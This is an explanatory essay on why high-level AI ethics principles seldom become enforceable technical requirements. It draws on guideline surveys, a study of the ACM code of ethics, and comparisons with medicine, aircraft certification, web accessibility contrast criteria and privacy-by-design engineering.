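# Why high-level AI principles rarely become enforceable technical requirements

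## What an enforceable requirement is, and how few principles become one

AI principles are short public statements that artificial intelligence should, for example, be fair, transparent and safe, and respect privacy. Companies, governments, professional bodies and campaign groups have published hundreds of them, most since 2016, and the vocabulary hardly varies. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 such documents and found transparency in 73, justice or fairness in 68 and privacy in 47. A promise of fair AI constrains nobody until someone decides what would count as breaking it, and very few of these documents contain anything that an engineer could test or an outsider could enforce. Researchers in ethics, law and software engineering have been asking why.

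### Requirements, rules and standards

A principle is a general statement of what AI should be or respect, such as "AI should be fair", and doesn't include a test. A technical requirement is a statement about a system or its development that someone can check and find met or unmet. Under ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, the international standard for writing requirements in systems and software engineering, a requirement should be, among other things, unambiguous (it has one reading), feasible (a team can meet it within its budget and the limits of the technology) and verifiable (an inspection or test can prove that the system meets it).

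A requirement is enforceable when someone other than the party bound by it can detect a breach and impose a consequence. A company that runs a flawless test every night but answers only to itself has a technical requirement that isn't enforceable. People in the field use "translation" to mean the whole process of turning a principle into an enforceable technical requirement.

Lawyers make a related distinction between rules and standards. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) defines it by when a law gets its content. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour, before anyone acts. Under a standard, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed, a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. (In engineering, "standard" means nearly the opposite, as in ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148.) Kaplow treats timing as separate from level of detail, so a fifty-page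 privacy code can still be a standard if its key words are "appropriate" and "reasonable". Kaplow argues that rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret, both for the person deciding how to act and for the judge.

A vague text can still be enforceable. Courts routinely enforce duties of reasonable care by deciding, after an accident, what care was required. A typical AI principle is worded like a legal standard, but no court applies it, so nobody ever decides what it requires.

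### One principle, followed down

In 2013, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel described the move from principles to requirements as a three-level hierarchy, with values at the top, norms for action in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Each lower level specifies the one above it and exists for its sake. An invented company that makes a voice assistant and has promised to respect its users' privacy might fill in the hierarchy as follows, then add what is needed for enforcement.

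| Element | In the example |
| --- | --- |
| Principle (the value) | Respect users' privacy. |
| Norm | Keep recordings of people's voices no longer than the service needs them. |
| Technical requirement | The system deletes raw audio within 24 hours of recording it. |
| Test | Every hour a script lists all stored audio files, backups included, and fails if any is older than 24 hours. |
| Owner (the person answerable, with the authority and resources to act) | The head of data storage, who can stop other teams from copying audio. |
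| Release gate (a check that a system must pass before release) | No new version goes out while the test fails. |
| Penalty | A regulator with access to the storage logs can fine the company for each day of breach. |

Somebody had to choose the 24-hour threshold, the value at which the requirement counts as met, because it cannot be derived from the principle of privacy. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that people make a new normative decision at every stage of translation, so every stage needs its own justification. Wide agreement on the principle does not carry over to the requirement, since two people who both care about privacy can disagree over whether 24 hours is too long, or whether the company should store voice recordings at all.

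Taking one element out at a time shows how translation breaks.

Suppose the company had written "deletes audio promptly". One assessor might pass a system that keeps recordings for a week, while another fails it on the same evidence. The requirement would then lack a decidable criterion, meaning a test worded so that two competent assessors with the same evidence reach the same verdict. The cause is ambiguity, which is common in the published documents. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022), a review of 200 documents, mentions two national papers with different ideas of privacy. A 2018 Chinese white paper describes using AI to obtain more information about people than they consented to share, while an Indian strategy paper states that the population must become aware enough to give effective consent.

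With the 24-hour limit restored, the requirement again has one clear meaning, but it may be impossible to test. If a contractor keeps copies of the audio on servers that the script cannot reach, for example, nobody can find out whether the company meets the requirement. Even a test that runs perfectly may not measure what the principle is about. The age of the audio files is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in, and the company could pass the test every hour while keeping full transcripts forever. For some principles, even a tolerable proxy is hard to find. Analysts at the policy institute Chatham House point out that a dataset with no evident harmful bias may become unrepresentative when the population changes, which makes it hard to draw an enforceable line between acceptable and unacceptable bias.

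Without the head of storage, the alert from the failed test goes to a mailing list that three teams read and none answers. *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) describes a common form of this ownership break as "ethics devolution", in which an institution publishes principles and leaves its employees to interpret them, although they may lack the expertise, the resources or the understanding of ethical risk to weigh one principle against another. The paper proposes that an independent board interpret the principles and set specific requirements for each stage of a system's life, and illustrates this with the UK Ministry of Defence's AI principles.

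The last point where a principle can fail is incentives, when failing a test neither blocks a launch nor brings a penalty. If the test fails two days before a launch, everyone may know what the requirement means, that the system breaches it, and who should fix it. But the speech team wants to keep the audio because it improves the product, and the company launches without fixing the problem.

Real cases are seldom this simple. A company that does not want to meet a requirement has good reason to leave it vague, so incentives may have caused a failure that seems due to ambiguous wording.

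### How many principles get that far

Jobin and colleagues read their 84 documents for meaning as well as keywords, and found no principle that appeared in all of them. Documents that shared a principle differed on what it means, why it matters, whom and what it covers, and how to implement it. The guidelines also left unclear who should enforce the principles. Several principles were not linked to the requirements that would put them into practice.

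Later reviewers looked specifically for enforcement. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, kept a public inventory of guidelines. *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) reports practical enforcement mechanisms in ten of the more than 160 documents the inventory then held, or about 6%. The standard was not high, since a company's guideline could count as binding under AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020) if an internal ethics board or ombudsperson could at least question a decision. Some documents that meet this standard would fail a test requiring that an outsider be able to impose a sanction.

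Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University searched more widely and found 634 "soft law" programmes on AI published between 2001 and 2019. Soft law sets expectations that governments cannot directly enforce. About 30% of the programmes publicly mentioned an enforcement or implementation mechanism, they report in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. That is five times AlgorithmWatch's share, but the definition of a mechanism probably accounts for much of the difference. The mechanisms listed in the OECD's *Soft law 2.0*, which covers the same programmes, include staff training, a budget, an internal "champion", a commitment from senior executives and third-party verification. A company can have the first four and still face no consequence for a breach. Of the 634 programmes, 158 were sets of principles and 60 were engineering standards, so fewer than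 one in ten were the kind of document most likely to contain checkable requirements.

Corrêa and colleagues classified their 200 documents by the kind of regulation each proposed. They found that 98% proposed non-binding guidance and 4.5% proposed legally binding rules (a document could propose both). Only 2% offered practical tools for carrying out the principles. Many of the documents came from companies and charities, which cannot make law, but even among those from government institutions, only 18.7% proposed binding rules.

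These figures support "rarely", with a reservation about how the researchers chose their samples. AlgorithmWatch deliberately left adopted legislation out of its inventory, and soft law is by definition law that governments cannot directly enforce. A principle that later developed into a statute, as some European guidelines did, therefore appears in such a count only as the original, unenforceable document. A better measure would track what courts, parliaments and regulators later did with each document. Corrêa and colleagues list such tracking among an earlier review's recommendations, but none of the counts above does it.

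The counts are also dated. Gutierrez and Marchant stopped at 2019, nearly two thirds of Corrêa and colleagues' documents date from 2017 to 2019, and AlgorithmWatch closed its inventory of 173 guidelines to submissions in April 2024. At least one leading AI company now uses different vocabulary. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) examined 424 articles on OpenAI's website from December 2015 to July 2025 and found a form of the word "ethics" in 16 of them. "Safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. Repeating the old searches for "ethics guidelines" today would miss much of what such a company promises.

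### Whether a code changes what developers do

A principle without enforcement could still be useful if developers followed it voluntarily. But Hagendorff reviewed 22 of the major AI ethics guidelines and concluded that most often they do not actually affect decisions in AI and machine learning.

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment that tested a related claim. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the largest professional bodies in computing, intends its code of ethics to serve as a basis for ethical decisions. The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience, and asked each to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told about half, chosen at random, that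 strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the backbone was the ACM code, showed them a short version and linked to the full text.

Everyone then worked through 11 short dilemmas, most of them adapted from developers' questions on an online forum. The subjects included collecting user data, honesty towards a customer, and taking an employer's code home. For each dilemma, participants picked one of two actions or "unsure". After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups on any dilemma, among either students or professionals. The result was the same when they excluded students who had apparently not read the code.

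The result is solid evidence against a large effect and weaker evidence against a small one. On the user-data dilemma, 52% of the students who saw the code chose the second action, compared with 35% of the control group. Among professionals, the figures were 59% and 46%. In groups of 29 to 56 people, gaps this size can easily arise by chance, but the study could also have missed a real effect this large. The paper's review of research in other fields includes several experiments that found fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and others that found no effect.

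One difference did emerge, in a dilemma about software that cheats a test. The dilemma resembled "Dieselgate", the scandal in which Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to lower their emissions only when they detected an inspection. None of the nineteen students who mentioned the case afterwards had agreed to write the software, while the other students were significantly more willing. The researchers suggest that news of real consequences may influence developers where a code of ethics does not. However, they did not assign knowledge of the case at random, and students who follow such news may differ in other ways.

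Nobody in the experiment stood to lose anything by ignoring the code. That matters because a meta-analysis of research on workplace codes, cited by Mittelstadt, found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect. Codes had an effect only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

### The comparison with medicine

Medicine is the standard example of a field where principles work, and the AI documents have converged on a similar set. Mittelstadt argues that doctors have four things that AI developers lack.

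Doctors share the aim of improving the patient's health and have a fiduciary duty to the patient, which is a legal obligation to put another person's interests first. AI developers mostly work for companies that owe their fiduciary duties to shareholders, and their work has no single equivalent of the patient. Doctors also have a long professional history in which failures led to norms. The American Medical Association's code dates from 1847, the Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many disciplines and share no such history, and they may never see the people their decisions harm.

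Medicine also has methods, tested in practice, for translating principles into requirements: ethics committees, accreditation, licensing, and precedents from hard cases. Several methods have been proposed for AI, but researchers have tried them mostly in universities, where there is little pressure to release products quickly. Medicine also holds its practitioners accountable. Negligent doctors face malpractice suits and can lose their licence to practise. The ACM can expel a member, but that person can keep programming because most countries don't require programmers to have a licence.

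All four are facts about institutions, not the wording of the principles. "Respect for autonomy" is no more precise than "AI should be fair". Mittelstadt notes that even in medicine, high-level principles seldom feature explicitly in clinical decisions; hospital policies and precedents guide daily practice. Medicine also started with vague principles, but it had people whose job was to make them specific. So vagueness cannot be the whole explanation for the weak effect of AI principles.

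Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, point out that principles conflict once people apply them, a problem that better wording would not remove. In the voice assistant example, deleting all audio within 24 hours serves privacy, but engineers need recordings to check whether the assistant mishears some accents more than others, and fairness is also one of the company's principles. Jobin and colleagues found the same conflict in the guidelines, between calls for larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias and calls to give people more control over their data. A list of principles does not rank them. Whittlestone and colleagues want the field to state such tensions openly and work out how to resolve them in particular cases.

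Defenders of principles, including Elizabeth Seger (2022), reply that critics are judging them by the wrong test. As Corrêa and colleagues summarise her argument, principles are a starting point for discussions about regulation and a way of bringing cultural context into the making of new rules. On this view, nobody should expect a principle to read like a specification. Schiff, Biddle and colleagues (2020) support part of the reply in *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?*, where they say that organisations publish these documents with different goals and that a document's success depends on its goal. Defenders can also point to figures cited by Corrêa and colleagues, which show that the number of AI-related bills passed into law rose from one in 2016 to 18 in 2021, although a rise after the principles appeared does not prove that the principles caused it.

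The two camps are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Whittlestone and colleagues themselves call agreement on principles important but "only a starting point". The camps still disagree about whether that agreement leads to anything further. Stix (2021), in *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, observes that governments often fail to act on AI ethics principles when they make policy. Mittelstadt worries that a company's public commitment to principles gives policymakers a reason not to regulate, in which case principles would replace regulation rather than lead to it.

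Seger's defence seems right about what principles are for, but it leaves open who turns them into enforceable requirements. Mittelstadt's account of medicine suggests that time alone won't do this, even though most AI principles are at most about a decade old. The American Medical Association's code of 1847 dealt only with professional conduct, and patients' autonomy became important much later. On his account, medicine changed because scandals forced revisions, and licensing boards and courts made doctors follow them.

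## How aircraft safety and web accessibility became testable

The principles that aircraft should be safe and that disabled people should be able to use websites are as vague as those for AI. In both fields, people turned the principle into a number that an engineer can check, and governments backed it with law. Aviation regulators can keep an unsafe design out of service, but nearly all of the most visited home pages break the accessibility criteria.

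### One in a billion per flight hour

US regulations for large aircraft require any catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable" and not to result from a single failure. A failure condition is the effect on the aircraft and the people in it when something fails. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs in the United States, and its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one accepted way to comply. Engineers list the possible failure conditions and sort them by severity, which determines how often each is allowed to occur.

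| Class | Typical effect | Allowed frequency in words | Upper limit per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | Probable | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work for the crew | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion |

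The last figure dates from the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators worked from a rate for severe accidents of about one per million flight hours, and made a rough estimate that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them. The rest is short arithmetic:

- Severe accidents from all causes: 1 in 1,000,000 per flight hour.
- Share due to systems: 1/1,000,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 10 million.
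- Share for each of 100 catastrophic failure conditions: 1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion.

The regulators assumed there were a hundred conditions rather than counting them, because adding up the probabilities of every hazard on the aircraft had proved onerous and somewhat impractical. They also chose to start from the existing accident rate, which made past experience the benchmark for what the public should tolerate. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982. It has kept the values because, combined with careful design, they have given acceptable safety in service, which is a better reason to trust them than their derivation.

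A probability of one in a billion per flight hour also fits the FAA's definition of "extremely improbable", which is roughly that nobody would expect to see the failure condition in the life of the fleet. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours in total. At one in a billion per hour, the expected number of occurrences of a given failure condition over that time is 0.09.

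A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so engineers have to calculate the probability instead of observing it. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if a main component fails after its backup has already failed unnoticed. If the main component fails once in a million flight hours, and the probability that the backup has already failed is 1 in 1,000, multiplying the two gives one catastrophe per billion flight hours. This calculation is valid only if the failures are independent. A single fire might destroy both parts, so manufacturers also have to look for common causes.

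The FAA treats the calculated probability as evidence when it decides whether a design passes. It may accept three in a billion as "on the order of" one in a billion, but a design that meets the figure can still fail if experience indicates that the failure can happen. With narrow exceptions, a manufacturer cannot justify a catastrophic single point of failure by calculating that the part will rarely break. The test therefore doesn't fully determine whether a design passes, but it works because the FAA makes the final decision.

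### Why software has no failure probability

Engineers can measure how often a hydraulic pump breaks, but software does not wear out. It usually fails because of a design error that exists in every copy and takes effect whenever the triggering conditions arise. *Introduction to DO-178C* (Rapita Systems, 2022) explains that there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for such errors. The FAA considers exhaustive testing of complex systems either impossible, because engineers cannot determine all the states a system may enter, or impractical, because of the number of tests.

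Aviation regulators look at how people develop aircraft software. DO-178C, a standard from the aviation body RTCA, has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* describes the guidance as consisting of objectives, activities for meeting them, and descriptions of the evidence that developers have met them. Developers should satisfy every objective for their software's level. For level C and above, for example, their tests must exercise every statement in the code.

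The objectives are technical requirements because an inspector can check each one, but they are proxies for safety. A developer who meets them all has shown that the work was disciplined, and nobody can convert that into a probability of a crash.

### How the 737 MAX ended up in the wrong class

Every number in the table depends on someone first classifying the hazard correctly. Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS. When a sensor reported too high an angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down.

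Boeing classed unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examined the reasoning behind that classification. Boeing had assumed that pilots would notice the stabiliser moving, counter it with the controls, and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser if it continued. Its simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the faulty sensor that might cause it. A real sensor fault would also set off alerts about conflicting speed and altitude readings and a stall warning that shakes the control column.

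The "major" classification brought looser safety requirements. The FAA's current scale allows a major failure to happen ten thousand times as often as a catastrophic one, and the ban on single points of failure covers only catastrophic conditions. In findings reproduced by the aviation analysis site AirInsight, Indonesian investigators said that a "major" rating also did not require two more rigorous analyses, one of which could have identified single-point failures. MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) lists this design among the nine contributing factors in the Indonesian report.

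On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. Over six minutes the aircraft trimmed itself nose-down more than 20 times, and the crew did not fully counter the last few. All 189 people on board died. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault, cut off the electric trim and landed safely. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after a similar sensor disagreement, killing 157. The NTSB found that none of the three crews, including the one that landed safely, had responded as Boeing assumed.

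The mistake lay in a judgement about how pilots would react, and the FAA still considers it infeasible to put a probability on crew error. The one-in-a-billion limit wasn't at fault, because nobody applied it to this hazard. A closer outside check might have caught the mistake. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by an international panel of aviation experts, found that the hazard assessment had not kept up with changes to MCAS. The FAA had delegated a high share of the approvals to Boeing and did not know enough about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. The panel also noted reports of undue pressure on the Boeing staff who did certification work for the FAA, so a bad assumption may not be the whole explanation. Congress later told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilot response times, and the 2024 guidance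 includes that instruction.

### From "perceivable" to 4.5 to 1

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web, publishes the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). Their four principles are that content should be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust (able to work with different browsers and with aids such as screen readers). Each principle has guidelines, and each guideline has success criteria, which *How does the WCAG color contrast formula work?* (2023) describes as "narrow, measurable requirements". Each criterion belongs to level A, AA or AAA. To conform at level AA, a page must meet every A and AA criterion.

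For example, the principle "perceivable" includes guideline 1.4, on making content easier to see and hear, which in turn includes criterion 1.4.3, on contrast. Ordinary text must have a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 with its background. Large text needs only 3 to 1, and logos are exempt.

W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* explains how W3C arrived at a minimum contrast ratio of 4.5 to 1. Older display standards recommended at least 3 to 1 for people with normal vision. Research associated 20/40 vision, which is typical at about age 80, with a roughly 1.5-fold loss of contrast sensitivity, so W3C multiplied 3 by 1.5. The same reasoning gives about 7 to 1 for 20/80 vision, which is the minimum at level AAA. W3C had to choose which of these groups the ordinary requirement should serve, because no experiment could settle that question.

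W3C's *Technique G18* sets out how to calculate the contrast ratio between text and its background. The calculation can be applied, for example, to grey text on a white background, where the text's red, green and blue values are all 119 out of 255.

1. Scale the value to between 0 and 1: 119 / 255 = 0.4667.
2. Convert it to a linear measure of light: ((0.4667 + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4 = 0.1845.
3. Combine the colours into relative luminance, L = 0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B. All three values are equal and the weights add up to 1, so L = 0.1845. For white, L = 1.
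4. Divide the lighter by the darker, adding 0.05 to each to allow for stray light on the screen: (1 + 0.05) / (0.1845 + 0.05) = 4.48.

Gray text with red, green and blue values of 119 has a contrast ratio of 4.48:1 on a white background, so it fails W3C's 4.5:1 minimum for normal-size text. If the designer changes each value to 118, the ratio becomes 4.54:1 and the text passes, though few readers would notice the difference. W3C does not allow rounding, so even 4.499:1 fails. Anyone who knows the text's size and colors can therefore calculate whether it meets the limit.

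The contrast ratio in web accessibility standards is a proxy for whether people can read the text. W3C warns that browsers may draw thin fonts much fainter than their specified colour, so a page can pass while its text remains hard to read. Other criteria depend more on human judgement. For example, software can detect that a photograph has no text description, but a person usually has to decide whether a description is good.

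### Legal force and actual compliance

Governments have adopted these criteria at different times and in different versions. The position in early December 2026 is as follows.

| Law | Who must comply | Version, level AA | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section 508 (US) | Federal agencies | WCAG 2.0 | Adopted in 2017 |
| Disabilities Act, Title II (US) | State and local governments | WCAG 2.1 | 26 April 2027, or 26 April 2028 for populations under 50,000 and special districts |
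| Section 504 health rule (US) | Recipients of federal health funding | WCAG 2.1 | 11 May 2027, or 10 May 2028 with fewer than 15 employees |
| Web Accessibility Directive (EU) | Public-sector websites and apps | WCAG 2.1 | Has relied on the current European standard since 2021 |
| European Accessibility Act (EU) | Companies selling certain products and services in the EU | WCAG 2.1 | 28 June 2025 |

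The two EU laws refer to the criteria through a harmonised standard, EN 301 549. If an organisation follows a harmonised standard, the law presumes it has met the matching legal duty. Ireland's National Disability Authority (2026) reports that a new version of EN 301 549, based on WCAG 2.2, came out on 2 September 2026. It will take legal effect once the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which the authority expects on 16 December.

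The United States has postponed its deadlines for web accessibility. The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) recounts that the department first proposed web rules in 2010, withdrew them in 2017, started again in 2023 and adopted the final rule in 2024. On 20 April 2026, four days before the first deadline, it extended the compliance dates by a year. University associations had cited the resources and staff time needed, and a federal office representing small businesses had argued that small governments lacked money and technical staff. The health department then delayed its own rule by a year, as the American Hospital Association (2026) reported. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) notes that the Department of Justice has also signalled a further review of the requirements. The lack of a test cannot explain these delays,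 because W3C had published the contrast criterion in 2008.

In February 2026, 95.9% of the home pages of the top million websites still had detectable breaches of level A or AA criteria, according to Nexer Digital's *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (2026). The figure comes from an annual scan by WebAIM, a non-profit that specialises in web accessibility. The share was 97.8% in 2019 and 94.8% in 2025, according to the web designer Matthias Ott (2026). Ott also reports that the same six kinds of error make up 96% of all those detected, including low-contrast text, the fault in the grey example above. The average page had 56.1 errors, up from 51 a year earlier, and WebAIM (2026) concludes that the web has become less accessible.

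A page with one error counts as failing, and the average page had 22.5% more elements than in 2025, according to Priority Pixels' *Web accessibility is getting worse according to the 2026 WebAIM Million report* (2026). Errors per element therefore fell by about 10%, though a disabled visitor still meets more errors on each page. Automated tools also miss many breaches, so the true failure rate is higher than 95.9%. But the sample is worldwide and includes many sites that none of these laws covers, so that figure is not the rate of lawbreaking. It does show that a precise, public and mostly cheap test does not produce compliance by itself, even when several governments support it.

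### How far the comparison with AI holds

Both fields began with a harm that people agreed on, whether a fatal crash or text that someone could not read. Engineers and regulators could therefore argue about how much of the harm to tolerate without first having to define it. But people who agree that AI should be fair often disagree about which outcomes are unfair.

The measures were also stable, so developers could work to the same targets for years. The FAA's probability limits go back to Concorde, and when W3C corrected a constant in its luminance formula in 2021, the change had no practical effect.

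An airline cannot carry passengers in an aircraft unless a regulator has certified its design, whereas anyone can publish a web page without prior approval, and enforcement comes later, if at all. This probably explains much of the difference in compliance, but not all of it. Only a handful of companies build large aircraft, while millions of people build websites, and a crash attracts far more attention than text that is hard to read.

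An AI developer could object that these are hand-picked successes, and that contrast is one of the easiest criteria in the guidelines. The Concorde regulators also had an accident rate to start from, because decades of flying had produced an accident record. AI has no comparable record and no agreed equivalent of a flight hour, so it would be premature to expect a one-in-a-billion figure for an AI model, especially when aviation has none for its own software.

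DO-178C is a fairer comparison, but even that standard may be too demanding. The FAA expects developers of complex systems to identify all the requirements, confirm that they are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. Nobody can write a complete list of requirements for a chatbot that will answer questions on any subject. But when regulators cannot measure a risk, they can still require particular design features or reliability demonstrations. The FAA did this for emergency evacuation equipment, which it exempted from the probability rules because it could not define suitable scenarios for calculating how often the equipment would fail when people needed it.

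The youth of the field is a weaker excuse for the missing authority, because aircraft regulators had the power to refuse a design first and added numbers later, when they needed them. The US government issued its first certificate for an aircraft design in 1927, more than thirty years before anyone did the Concorde arithmetic. In those decades, regulators approved or refused designs on engineering judgement. By 1982, when the FAA issued *AC 25.1309-1*, aircraft systems had become so complex that tests and past experience were sometimes not enough for a responsible judgement, and the FAA turned to more formal analysis.

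## Deciding what the principle demands: privacy by design

Privacy by design is the idea that engineers should build privacy protection into a system from the start. Regulators took it up in the 1990s, and since May 2018 it has been a legal duty in the European Union, with fines for breaches. But people who agree that software should respect privacy still disagree about what that requires engineers to build.

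### Seven principles and what they would change

The phrase is older than the software debate. Dewitte, in *A Brief History of Data Protection by Design*, traces it to architects of the 1960s, who used it about homes. In the early 1980s the cryptographer David Chaum designed anonymous messaging and untraceable payments, and engineers later called such tools privacy-enhancing technologies. Ann Cavoukian, the privacy commissioner of Ontario, Canada, turned the idea into a general programme. Cavoukian, in *The 7 Foundational Principles*, lists these:

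1. Proactive not reactive: prevent invasions of privacy before they happen.
2. Privacy as the default setting: a person who does nothing is still protected.
3. Privacy embedded into design: privacy is part of the system's core, not an add-on.
4. Full functionality: serve privacy and other legitimate goals together, without unnecessary trade-offs.
5. End-to-end security: protect data from collection to destruction.
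6. Visibility and transparency: let outsiders verify that the system works as promised.
7. Respect for user privacy: put the individual's interests first.

The world's privacy commissioners unanimously endorsed the principles of privacy by design in 2010. One way to test such a principle is to ask what an engineer would build differently because of it.

The second principle can be tested. Suppose the voice assistant from the first section has a setting that lets the company keep recordings to improve its speech recognition. The principle requires that setting to be off in a new account. A tester can create an account, change nothing, talk to the device and check for stored audio. Cavoukian adds that where the need for the data is unclear, the default must be the most protective one.

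The fourth principle gives engineers little guidance when deleting recordings conflicts with keeping them to check for misheard accents. It requires them to look for a design that serves both goals, and they may find one, for instance by paying volunteers to record themselves. If they don't, the principle doesn't help them choose between the goals. Cavoukian wants trade-offs rejected "as often being unnecessary", which implies that some are necessary, but she gives no way to recognise them. One engineer could keep the audio and another delete it, and both could claim to have followed the principle.

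Cavoukian did not present the list as a specification. She offered it as a framework from which others might develop detailed criteria for audits.

### The engineers' objection and the toll road

The best-known technical critique is *Engineering Privacy by Design* (2011), in which Seda Gürses, Carmela Troncoso and Claudia Diaz criticised the principles as circular. The third principle, for example, is that Privacy by Design "is embedded into the design and architecture of IT systems", which doesn't specify what to embed. In an Oxford Internet Institute talk of the same title that year, Diaz argued that engineers should start from data minimisation, which means collecting and disclosing only the personal data that the purpose requires.

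Their main example was road pricing. In 2009 the European Commission defined a common electronic toll service, in which a unit in each car can record the car's position by satellite. The obvious design sends the whole trail to the toll company, which works out the bill and learns everywhere the driver has been. Troncoso (2017), in *Engineering Privacy by Design*, reasons towards a different one:

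1. Fix exactly what the system is for. Here, it charges people according to their driving.
2. Separate the parts that the driver controls, such as the unit in the car, from those that the company controls.
3. List the data and what each item is for. Location data serve to compute the bill, billing data to charge the driver, personal data to send the bill and payment data to settle it.
4. Ask which items the company itself needs. It needs the amount due but not the locations, so the car can do the calculation.
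5. Give the company another way to catch cheats, since it can no longer check the bill against the trail.

The last step is the difficult one, because a driver could switch the unit off, fake the satellite signal or apply the wrong prices. Balasch, Rial and colleagues, in *PrETP*, solved the problem with cryptographic commitments. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: the company cannot read what is inside, and the driver cannot change it later. The unit cuts each journey into segments and sends the company a commitment to the place and time of each segment, and another to its price. For a price *p*, the second commitment is

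c = g₀ᵖ × g₁ʳ (mod n)

where *r* is a random number that hides the price, and g₀, g₁ and n are public. Multiplying commitments adds the prices inside them. For three segments costing €2, €3 and €1,

c₁ × c₂ × c₃ = g₀²⁺³⁺¹ × g₁^(r₁ + r₂ + r₃) (mod n).

The unit reveals only the total fee of €6 and the sum of the random numbers. The company computes the right-hand side from those two figures and checks that it matches the product of the commitments. The unit must also prove that every price comes from the official list. Otherwise a driver could hide one large negative price among hundreds of correct ones, and a random check would almost certainly miss it.

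To catch false locations, roadside cameras photograph number plates at random. The company then requires the unit to open the one envelope that matches the photograph. A driver who had switched the unit off has no such envelope. An honest driver reveals nothing new, because the photograph already shows where the car was.

The method yields a testable requirement that no location data leave the car except in answer to a spot check. Balasch and colleagues ran their prototype on a small embedded processor and judged it cheap enough for commercial use. But the method depends on the first step, and many services have no function as definite as charging for road use. Troncoso also warns that cryptographic designs are expensive and require expertise. In the toll design, more cameras would catch more cheats but also record more drivers' movements.

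The critics later found that their own key term was ambiguous. Troncoso calls data minimisation "a bad metaphor", because the toll system as a whole holds no less data. The location trail just stays in the car. The design minimises risk and the trust that drivers have to place in others. An engineer who took "minimise" literally might record a car's position less often and still send every reading to the company.

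Pohle (2019), in *Privacy and Data Protection by Design*, argues that engineers deserve the same criticism as lawyers here. A system is secure only against the threats its designers considered, and their choice of threats depends on their theory of privacy. The toll system protects drivers from the toll company and from eavesdroppers, but not from someone with physical access to the car, who could attach a tracker.

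### Eight strategies between the law and the code

*Privacy Design Strategies* (Hoepman, 2012) derives design strategies from European data protection law. Hoepman noticed that developers had plenty of tools for late in a project, such as encryption, but were "basically empty handed" at the beginning, when they made the decisions that mattered most. He pictured a system as a database table with a row for each person and used the law to work out how the table should change. This gave four strategies: remove rows and columns, split the table, merge rows into totals, and hide what remains. Four more strategies cover how an organisation treats the people whose data it holds.

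| Strategy | What it demands | Possible use in the voice assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimise | Process as little personal data as possible | Discard sound that does not follow the wake word |
| Hide | Keep personal data out of plain view | Encrypt the recordings |
| Separate | Process data in separate compartments | Recognise speech on the device |
| Aggregate | Use the least detail that is still useful | Count failed requests per day, not per person |
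| Inform | Tell people what happens to their data | Show a light while recording |
| Control | Give people a say over their data | Let users delete recordings |
| Enforce | Have a lawful privacy policy and make it stick | Block staff who have no permission to listen |
| Demonstrate | Be able to prove compliance | Keep access logs for an auditor |

The strategies guide a design team more than the seven principles do, because they give it eight things to consider before it writes any code. They are still not requirements, because someone has to choose the numbers. In one of Hoepman's examples, smart electricity meters report totals for every 15 minutes instead of live readings, but the strategy doesn't determine the length of that interval.

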